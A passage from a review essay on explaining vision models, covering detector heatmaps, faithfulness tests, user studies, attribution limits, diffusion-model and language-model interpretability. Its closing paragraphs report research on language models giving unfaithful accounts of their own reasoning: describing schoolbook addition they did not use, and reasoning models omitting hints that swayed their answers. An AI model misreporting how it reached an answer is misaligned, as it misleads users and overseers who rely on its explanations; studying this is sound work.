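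ODAM was tested mainly on FCOS, a one-stage detector. The class heatmaps concentrated on the middle of the object, while those for the box coordinates reached towards its edges. On COCO, the heatmap's brightest point was in the correct box 91.9 per cent of the time with ODAM and 82.6 per cent with D-RISE. ODAM also did better on insertion (50.3 against 43.4), but only marginally better on deletion (72.7 against 73.4, where lower is better).

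D-RISE failed almost completely in crowds. On CrowdHuman, which averages 22.6 people per image, the brightest point of its heat map fell in the right box for 1.5 per cent of detections, compared with 95.5 per cent for ODAM. Zhao and Chan explain that every object in this dataset belongs to the same class, so class similarity does little to distinguish the candidates. Taking the maximum over candidates probably makes this worse, because a neighbour's overlapping box can keep the score high when a mask hides the target.

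Zhao and Chan also trained detectors to produce distinct heatmaps for different objects. In crowds, this reduced the share of the heatmap's brightness that fell on other people from 57 to 51 per cent, but it also lowered the insertion score on COCO from 50.3 to 46.7. They suggest a trade-off, because a heatmap that stays strictly on one object can't show any use of context.

In the ODAM paper's measurements, ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE takes about three minutes per picture on the same detector. However, ODAM needs white-box access. G-CAME, another gradient-based method, separates objects more crudely. It multiplies a class activation map by a bell-shaped mask centred on the detected object, which also dims any evidence further away, such as the tap above the sink.

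### Transformer detectors

DETR and related detectors use a transformer that keeps track of objects internally with a fixed set of vectors called object queries, each of which produces one candidate detection. In a series of layers, each query gathers information from the image through cross-attention, and the attention weights show how much it takes from each region.

Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, turn these weights into a heatmap without computing gradients or running the detector again. They select the query with the highest value of class probability times box overlap, which is close to the D-RISE score. They then combine the query's attention maps from six layers in a way that favours regions with high attention in all of them. Their comparison on COCO includes VPS, a black-box method that works with 50 regions of the picture. These are the results for DINO, the most accurate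 of their five detectors:

| Method | Brightest point in the right box | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 21% | 0.495 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| ODAM | 82% | 0.325 | 0.278 | 0.25 |
| D-RISE (2,000 masks) | 72% | 0.319 | 0.246 | 55.7 |
| VPS | 35% | 0.317 | 0.281 | 118.3 |
| EIVE | 73% | 0.322 | 0.318 | 0.08 |

EIVE's clearest advantage is speed. It also located objects best on the other four detectors, reaching 99.6 per cent on Deformable DETR. But the four methods designed for detectors have nearly the same deletion scores, and EIVE's was the best on only one of the five detectors. Xiang and colleagues explained only objects that the detector had found correctly, so the comparison doesn't cover errors, which users may most want to understand.

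EIVE also has a theoretical weakness. The target score selects the query and determines how much each layer counts, but the attention weights are the same whether the explanation is for the label or an edge of the box. As in a vision transformer, the image regions have also exchanged information before the query attends to them.

D-RISE did worse in each successive comparison. The brightest point of its heatmap was in the right box for 97 per cent of detections in its own paper, 83 per cent in Zhao and Chan's test on COCO, and 59 to 74 per cent in the test by Xiang and colleagues. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the detectors, the number of masks and the selection of objects all differed. But each comparison came from researchers promoting their own method, and each time that method did best on most measures.

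Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO detect whatever a text prompt names rather than a fixed list of classes. The D-RISE formula could probably use match scores for the phrases in the prompt instead of class probabilities. But the prompt is also part of the input, so a heatmap over the image would explain only part of the result.

*Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) describes research on explaining object detectors as "limited and relatively scarce" compared with work on classifiers, although Dehghani's thesis from the same year lists object detection among the widely researched tasks. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad searched Google Scholar for "Explainable AI" together with "Object Detection" and found 1,070 articles from 2022 and 3,680 from 2024. These counts show rapid growth but overstate the amount of work, because the search includes any article that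 contains both phrases.

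## How explanations are tested, and what the tests found

Heatmaps for detectors and vision transformers often did well on one test and badly on another. One reason is that some tests measure faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used, while others measure plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. If a classifier recognises horses by a caption in the corner of the photograph, a faithful heatmap marks the caption, but most people would think the heatmap was wrong.

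Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a picture can look like a good explanation even if no model was used to make it. They applied an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, to pictures from ImageNet. The filter is not trained and uses no information about classes, yet its output closely resembled the heatmaps from some well-known explanation methods. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may well take it as the reason for the label "bird".

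### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph, so a test of faithfulness has to use some other evidence. The deletion and insertion tests use the classifier's own scores, recorded after each step of removing or adding pixels in order of importance. The result is the area under the curve of these scores. These are the results for two heatmaps of the dog photograph with three patches (head, body and lawn):

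| Test | Order of patches | Scores, from start to end | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | Head, body, lawn | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Deletion | Lawn, head, body | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | Head, body, lawn | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion | Lawn, head, body | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.43 |

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.30 for the first heatmap and −0.23 for the second. Both tests use only the order of the attributions, so neither checks whether the head's attribution should be 0.3 or 0.45.

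Both tests rely on the assumption that the score falls because information is missing, not because the picture looks strange. Masking methods rely on the same assumption and have the same weakness. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on these tests is highly sensitive to what fills the removed area. In the dog photograph, for example, a grey fill gives a deletion area of 0.40 when the head is removed first and 0.43 when the body is removed first, so the heatmap that ranks the head first wins. A blur that leaves the head fairly recognisable could reverse this result. If blurring the head alone lowers the score to 0.8, the body alone to 0.7, and both to 0.3, the areas are 0.57 with the head first and 0.53 with the body first, so the other heatmap wins.

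Some researchers respond by using several fills. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, average-coloured and blurred fills. This makes the ranking depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it doesn't establish which fill is right.

The pointing game, which checks whether a heatmap's brightest point falls inside the labelled object's box, measures faithfulness only if the model used that object. If a detector finds sinks partly by their taps, a faithful heatmap should also highlight the taps, but the pointing game would count an error if the brightest point were on a tap outside the box. The game is still useful for detectors, where each heatmap has to explain the detection of one object among many, but a high score mainly shows that the heatmap matches the boxes people drew.

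Robustness tests measure how much a heatmap changes when the picture changes slightly, and complexity tests favour heatmaps with few bright areas. A heatmap that marked the same single pixel in every picture would score perfectly on both.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a heatmap depends on the trained model at all. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They did this with Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and with smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

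In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new pictures. If its heatmaps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't be showing how pictures relate to labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, the combination that Selvaraju and colleagues used to bring out a cat's stripes and pointed ears. The heatmaps from these two failed methods hardly changed even when every layer was random, so such details may come largely from the photograph rather than the classifier.

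The result for integrated gradients depends on how one compares the heatmaps. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image itself stays visible in the heatmap, and the shape of a bird remained visible even after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues found that the heatmaps from before and after randomisation stayed similar when they ranked pixels by absolute value. When they kept the signs, which randomisation had scrambled, the correlation fell to about zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation close to zero after randomising only the last layer. The attributions therefore did depend on the model, but a person looking at the heatmap could easily have missed it.

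In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the heatmaps of a trained and an untrained network may both mark it and look right. They built tasks in which the answer lies in a known part of the picture. In one, each image combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed, as did plain gradients. The paper shows examples rather than statistics, but a few examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to the model.

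Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a heatmap of pure random noise does extremely well on the weight test, because it is different every time and so changes as much as the test could require. The test therefore favours plain gradients, which are noisy.

Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the weights in one layer may not change a network very much. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations around the randomised layer, and the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful heatmap should also stay partly the same. When they instead tested explanations by blurring the most relevant regions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on three networks. This ranking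 was roughly the reverse of the one from the randomisation test.

At least four of the six researchers had helped to introduce LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on LRP. They accept that a heatmap should change when the model does, and recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check. That seems right, because a heatmap that stays the same when the whole network is randomised is a serious warning, at least on that task, but one heatmap isn't better than another just because it changes more. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied both randomisation tests to detectors.

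### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the problem of unnatural pictures by letting the network get used to them. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the most important pixels in each picture, from 10 to 90 per cent of them, with the average colour.
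3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Repeat this five times.

If the heatmaps found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. The comparison that matters is with pixels removed at random.

Random removal also showed why retraining was necessary. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68 per cent on complete pictures. After 90 per cent of the pixels were removed, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a retrained one still reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original network's drop must therefore have come from the pictures being unlike those it was trained on, not from lost information. Any deletion test without retraining mixes these two effects.

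Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of estimating pixel importance on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages several heatmaps, did worse than a single heatmap. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal. One squares the values before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance. Neither keeps the sign, so a pixel that counts strongly against the label can also rank as important.

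These results look very bad for the basic methods, but ROAR can also give a faithful heatmap a bad score, because the retrained network is not the one the heatmap explains. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves only by snow. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to recognise wolves by their fur. Accuracy barely drops, so the faithful heatmap scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when information is redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of it is removed, so they measure accuracy at several levels of removal.

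Song, Cha and Seo found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) that the shape of the removed area also strongly affects accuracy after retraining. They removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs at random, without using a heatmap. Accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when they removed scattered pixels and 28 per cent when they removed one rectangle. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from their surroundings, while a rectangle may cover the bird's whole head.

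They then blurred existing heatmaps, which makes the removed areas more compact. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, because it uses only the heatmap. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such side effects. On ROAR, only Grad-CAM showed no clear change, perhaps because its heatmaps are already smooth. A good ROAR result therefore doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful. The poor results are harder to dismiss, though scattered pixels partly explain them.

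### Known answers and shortcuts

Images designed so that researchers can measure how much each part matters avoid some of these difficulties. *FunnyBirds*, from Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), consists of computer-generated cartoon birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. The software can draw the same bird without its beak and without leaving a grey hole. The change in the classifier's score then shows how much the beak mattered, and researchers can compare this with the importance that an explanation gives the beak. The limitation is that cartoon birds are much simpler than photographs.

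Another approach is to plant a shortcut in the training data and see whether explanations reveal it. The results are mixed. LIME helped people notice that a classifier relied on snow, and D-RISE marked the coloured dots that a detector had learned to associate with fire hydrants. But when Kim and colleagues added written words to pictures, people who saw heatmaps did no better than chance at judging the network's reliance on the word. Judging how much a word matters compared with the rest of the picture is harder than seeing that a heatmap includes the snow. Written words also have sharp edges, which many heatmaps mark whether or not the network relies on the word.

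In the best-known success, heatmaps revealed a shortcut that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP to an older type of image classifier, and the heatmaps for "horse" highlighted a line of text at the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the data had this tag, which named their source. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Forming a hypothesis from a heatmap and then testing it on edited pictures is probably the most dependable way to use a heatmap, because the conclusion doesn't depend on the heatmap being faithful.

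### Studies with users

A faithful heatmap is of little use if people can't do anything with it, and several studies have tested this directly.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues showed over a thousand people a classifier's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and asked them to predict its output for new pictures. Heatmaps helped people detect a bias such as the wolf classifier's and learn how a classifier told similar leaves apart. They didn't help with a set of ImageNet pictures that the classifier often got wrong. The usual faithfulness scores were also a poor guide to which heatmap methods helped.

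In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods*, Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021) asked people to accept or reject a classifier's label. On the difficult task of telling dog breeds apart, people shown heatmaps did worse than the classifier on its own. Similar training pictures were at least as useful as heatmaps.

*HIVE* (2022), by Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues, tested Grad-CAM and models with built-in explanations, including ProtoPNet. Participants tended to believe the explanations even when the prediction was wrong, and had trouble using them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

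These results are fairly consistent. Heatmaps can help people find a systematic flaw that occupies a visible part of many pictures, but they help much less in deciding whether to trust a single prediction. For example, a heatmap can mark a dog's face whether the classifier predicted the right breed or a wrong one.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that better software can't remove. They consider a user who wants to know how the score would respond if one feature changed within a certain range around its present value. Would the score rise, fall or stay the same? Their theorem has three main assumptions:

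- The attribution method is complete, so the attributions sum to the difference between the score and its baseline value. It is also linear, meaning that if the model merely adds up a separate function of each feature, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user asks about. A black image usually does.
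- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in different ways near the input and to follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are.

Under these assumptions, no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than random guessing. For instance, a rule guaranteed to identify at least 80 per cent of the cases in which the score would fall can't also be guaranteed to get more than 20 per cent of the other cases right. Guessing "fall" at random 80 per cent of the time gives the same guarantee.

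A single pixel is enough to show why. Let its brightness run from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.5, and compare three invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Score rises |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Score falls |
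| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, whatever the score does near 0.5. The proof extends this to many features and shows that, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, some model has both.

The theorem rules out two common ways of reading an attribution. A positive value doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a value of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that some patient entry requirements had no effect on the measured benefit. That conclusion may be true, but the Shapley values alone don't establish it.

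The proof relies on worst cases, which may not reflect how real networks behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether attributions could show in which direction to change a feature, and whether the model was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. However, the image experiments treated single pixels as features, while people usually look at whole regions. The theorem also covers groups of features, but these experiments don't show how often it matters for such groups in practice.

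Attributions are still reliable for linear models. A plain gradient correctly measures what it is defined to measure, the effect of a sufficiently small change. Integrated gradients and Shapley values still divide up the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, as their definitions require. Anyone who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can also change it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell, with over 90 per cent reliability, whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, provided that the model's score can't change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method is practical only for narrow questions.

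*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on different features from the same correlated group. Retraining may therefore change the ranking without changing the model's accuracy.

### Disagreement between the measures

The many imperfect tests often disagree about which methods are best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with each other, and that the best method on one measure is often the worst on another.

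*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies cases in which two measures rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures it considers are sufficiency, which is how much the score drops when only the selected parts remain (lower is better), and comprehensiveness, which is how much it drops when those parts are removed (higher is better). These can disagree, even though both sound like reasonable definitions of importance. Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lead has a "dog" score of 0.9. The head scores 0.6 with or without the lead, while the body scores 0.4 alone and 0.8 with the lead. The head is then a better explanation than the body by sufficiency (a drop of 0.3 against 0.5) but a worse one by comprehensiveness (0.1 against 0.3).

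| Selected part | Score with only this part | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this part | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Body | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The head is the better explanation by the first measure and the body by the second. More careful measurement wouldn't settle which is better, because the two measures test different things.

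Current rankings are therefore hard to interpret. On vision transformers, Grad-CAM did very well in one recent pointing game but no better than a random order in another study's masking test. Attention rollout showed the opposite pattern in some of these comparisons. Interpretation is harder still for some newer methods, because they learn to do well on the tests themselves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. *Learn to Rank* trains its method, AHA, to order pixels by importance, and reports that AHA can match or beat methods that search for a separate mask for each picture. The paper acknowledges that this result may merely reflect what AHA learned to optimise, and adds other measures, including ROAD and a benchmark based on object outlines. But ROAD still works by removing pixels, and a heatmap can match an object's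 outline without being faithful.

The same disagreements appear when researchers apply these methods to generative models. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares ways of tracing a vision-language model's answers back to its input. On questions from the MMStar benchmark that the model answered correctly, AttnLRP did better than attention rollout on the usual insertion test (0.560 against 0.541) but worse on a variant called MAS (0.389 against 0.403). The paper's own method did best on both tests.

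Moving a method to a generative model doesn't make it more faithful. If integrated gradients can't show how a classifier's score would respond to a brighter pixel, they can't show how the next token's probability would respond to a similar change in a picture given to a vision-language model. The problem may also be harder to notice, because there are no agreed measures for generated content. Attributions over words differ slightly, because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem assumes features that can take more than a few values, and a word is usually either present or absent. But a word's attribution can still differ from the effect of removing the word, just as the head in the first dog photograph had a Shapley value of 0.45 although hiding it lowered the score by only 0.3. A user who wants to know whether a language model would have answered differently without a certain word can find out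 by removing the word and running the model again.

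## How much research there is on generative models, and of what kind

Publication counts from three published searches should help show whether researchers have neglected generative models. For object detectors, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad got about 9,860 results from Google Scholar. For diffusion models, Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, collected 1,489 records and kept 81 studies. For generative AI in general, *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review from the University of Jyväskylä, found 261 records and kept 63.

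| Search | Period | Raw results | Studies in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI and object detection | Up to May 2025 | About 9,860 | No comparable screening |
| Interpretability of diffusion models | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,489 | 81 |
| Explainable AI and generative AI | January 2020 to April 2025 | 261 | 63 |

There is 7 or 157 times as much research on detectors as on generative models, depending on which figures one compares, but neither ratio means much.

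### Why the figures can't be divided

The detector figure is a raw count of search results. Lakhani and colleagues removed 208 duplicates from their records and then rejected 1,105 more, mostly as off-topic (some were about diffusion in physics). They read the remaining 176 in full and kept 64, about 4 per cent of the original records, then added 17 found through citations or by hand. The Jyväskylä review kept about 24 per cent. At those rates, the 9,860 results for detectors would yield between 420 and 2,400 studies. The true number could well be lower, because Google Scholar also searches the full text of articles, while the Jyväskylä search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords.

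Small changes in search wording can also greatly change the number of results. When Lakhani and colleagues shortened one search term from "interpretab" to "interpret", which also finds words such as "interpreting", the number of results in the engineering database IEEE Xplore rose from 339 to 2,472. For detectors, writing out "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "AI" reduced the Google Scholar total from about 9,860 to 6,810.

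The fields also differ in age. Gradient heatmaps for image classifiers date from 2013, while diffusion models only became popular after 2020, and only five of the 81 diffusion studies appeared before 2023. The age difference has a limited effect on the detector figure, since about 8,540 of the 9,860 results date from 2022 or later.

The biggest problem with the Jyväskylä search is probably its choice of terms. It required both a term such as "explainable AI" and one such as "generative AI". Many researchers who study the inside of a diffusion model call their work "interpretability" and their model a "diffusion model", so the search would miss their papers. The Jyväskylä review lists only four studies of diffusion models, while the other review's search, which ended a month earlier, led to 81. The Jyväskylä review excluded preprints, but only about a fifth of the 81 were preprints. The two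 reviews also used partly different databases, which may explain some of the gap.

Some of the studies the Jyväskylä search found aren't about generation. One applied LIME and SHAP to a language model fine-tuned to detect cyber-harassment. Another used Grad-CAM to show how images from diffusion models differ from real photographs. Both explain a classification, so there is an obvious score to explain. A count of papers on "explainable generative AI" can therefore miss most of the relevant research and still include work on classifiers.

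### A count with one yardstick

A fair comparison would apply the same search and criteria to both kinds of model. The closest is a survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They searched the 2023 and 2024 papers of three major machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for "explainable", "interpretable" and related words, and found 617 that were mainly about explaining models. A language model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

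Computer vision applications appeared in 46 per cent of the papers and language applications in 26 per cent, a ratio of less than two to one and far from the ratios that the raw counts suggested. But these figures compare images with text rather than discriminative with generative models. A paper on a diffusion model probably counts as vision, and a paper on a classifier of film reviews counts as language. The term "large language model" doesn't reliably identify generative models either. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for large language models, includes BERT, which people mostly use to classify or compare texts, not to write them. The survey states that the literature "lacks a systematic focus on LLMs", but its evidence is that earlier surveys covered traditional models broadly, which is weak evidence of how many individual studies there are.

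There is clearly a large amount of research on interpreting language models. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) retrieved over 14,000 papers and used a language model to select those about interpreting models that process language, which left about 2,000. They report that the number of papers doubled after large language models arrived. Some of the 2,000 papers are about text classifiers rather than generative models, but the field was not neglected even in 2024.

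The conference survey is more informative about methods. Of the papers it covered, 31 per cent were about concept-based explanations, 19 per cent about mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what computation a network's internal parts carry out), and 18 per cent about heatmaps and other feature attributions. Some papers fell into more than one category. Heatmaps were a minority interest at these conferences for all kinds of model, so a count of only the descendants of LIME and Grad-CAM would miss most of the research.

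### What researchers study in diffusion models

Of the 81 diffusion studies, 35 analyse latent space, 14 analyse the denoising process, and 16 are classed as "data attribution". Ten of those 16 trace a generated picture back to the prompt or another input, often with cross-attention maps. Five trace it back to training images, and one identifies which type of model made it.

The studies of denoising examine when different parts of a picture form. In early work, Choi and colleagues found that a diffusion model generates the coarse structure first and the detail later. A classifier has no equivalent process, because it computes its answer in a single pass.

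So much of the research in the review concerns the model's internals partly because Lakhani and colleagues excluded studies that treated the diffusion model as a black box. They would probably have excluded a method such as Dehghani's, which involves changing the words of an instruction and seeing how the picture changes. The 81 studies therefore show that there is substantial research on the internals of diffusion models, but not how much black-box research exists.

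### Directions in latent space

An image generator, like a classifier tested with TCAV, can have directions in its activations that stand for concepts. Researchers can move the activations along such a direction and see the effect in the resulting picture, without needing a target score.

Most of the diffusion models in the review use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image to a small grid of activations and then enlarges it again. In a study that Lakhani and colleagues call foundational, *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2023), Kwon, Jeong and Uh edited pictures by changing the activations *h* in this narrowest layer:

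*h*′ = *h* + *s* × Δ*h*

Δ*h* is the direction for a change such as "smiling", and *s* sets its strength. They learned each direction by using CLIP to compare the edited pictures with a description of the change, without changing the generator's weights. At every denoising step, the model combines an estimate of the finished picture with a component that points back towards the noise. They shifted only the estimate, because the same shift in both components would largely cancel out. The learned directions also worked on other pictures.

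This is stronger evidence than a heatmap in one respect, because if adding Δ*h* makes a face smile, the direction certainly affects the output. But the generator may not have used this direction when it made a particular smiling face without the edit. The direction for "smiling" may also change the person's apparent age. DiffEx had the same problem with unintended changes.

Another limitation, as with TCAV, is that somebody has to choose the concept. Conceptor (Chefer and colleagues, 2024) partly avoids this by learning which words from the model's vocabulary best reproduce its pictures of a concept. It showed that the model represented a snake partly as a twisted gecko, which few people would have thought to test.

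Lakhani and colleagues say this research is still at an early stage. The directions are hard to predict and can differ between subjects, and methods for mapping them across models are lacking. They counted only four studies of diffusion models built on transformers, although Stable Diffusion switched from a U-Net to a transformer in 2024. A transformer has no narrow middle layer like the U-Net's, so results about that layer don't carry over directly.

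### Tracing an output to the training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. An artist who suspects that a generator copied a painting needs this kind of explanation, because a heatmap over the prompt could only show which words led to the copy.

The most direct test would be to remove the painting from the training data, train the model again and see what changes. For a large model this costs far too much, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. TracIn, a method originally for supervised models such as classifiers, uses copies of the model saved during training:

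influence = Σ_c η_c × (∇*L*_train · ∇*L*_output)

For each saved copy *c*, ∇*L*_train is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to the model's weights, ∇*L*_output is the same gradient for the loss on the output, and η_c is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In a model with two weights, gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 3) have a dot product of 5. With one saved copy and a learning rate of 0.1, the influence is 0.5, which is positive because a step that reduced the loss on the training example would also have reduced the loss on the output.

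A diffusion model has a different loss at every denoising step, and the size of the gradients varies greatly between steps. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that this distorts estimates of training images' influence. If one image's gradients are ten times as large as another's because of the step at which they were computed, its estimated influence is also ten times as large, and it may look important for almost every output. Their version, Diffusion-ReTrac, rescales the gradients to correct for this. Georgiev and colleagues (2023) adapted another method for classifiers, TRAK, and computed a separate influence score for each denoising step, which can show that a training example influenced the picture more at one stage than at another.

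Both adaptations show that generative models don't always need entirely new methods. Each started from a method for supervised models and replaced the target score with a loss already used to train the diffusion model. But a low loss only means that the model is good at removing noise from that image. It doesn't isolate the brushwork or the composition, which may be what the artist cares about.

There is also little research on data attribution, which means tracing a model's output to its training data. Only five of the 81 diffusion studies do this, and only about a dozen (2 per cent) of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted are about it.

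### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Researchers who study language models often look for concepts without choosing them in advance. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading the neurons one by one, as Network Dissection does, gives a confusing picture. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of many directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

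*h* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

*h* is the list of activations at one token, *b* a constant, *d*ᵢ the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ its strength, which is zero for most features. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 4 and the constant is zero, one feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 describes both exactly.

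In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on the activations of a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. As with the directions in diffusion models, changing the feature showed that it affected the output. But the features left up to 35 per cent of the variation unexplained, and a feature's name is still an interpretation of the examples that activate it.

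A list of features doesn't show how they combine to produce an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, used attribution graphs to show this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute made of such features, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the score of the next token. Asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" led to features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with features for "California", the answer changed to "Sacramento".

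Like a heatmap, an attribution graph explains a single number, the score of a chosen token. It also shows the intermediate steps, which a heatmap over the words of the question leaves out. But the method has serious limits. The graph describes a substitute model that doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

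A keyword search for "attribution graph" can also be misleading. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2025) uses the term for a different method, which links the feature maps of an image generator with weights from Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer, which an ordinary image classifier can't do. Users need no special software for this, and the explanation can mention anything that words can express. Calderon and Reichart found that, in fields other than language processing, nearly half of the papers on interpreting language models used explanations in natural language.

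But such an explanation may be unfaithful, as Lindsey and colleagues show. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer instead described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their text could be a better guide to how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, or data hidden in the prompt that contains the answer. They asked each question with and without the hint. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should have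 mentioned the hint.

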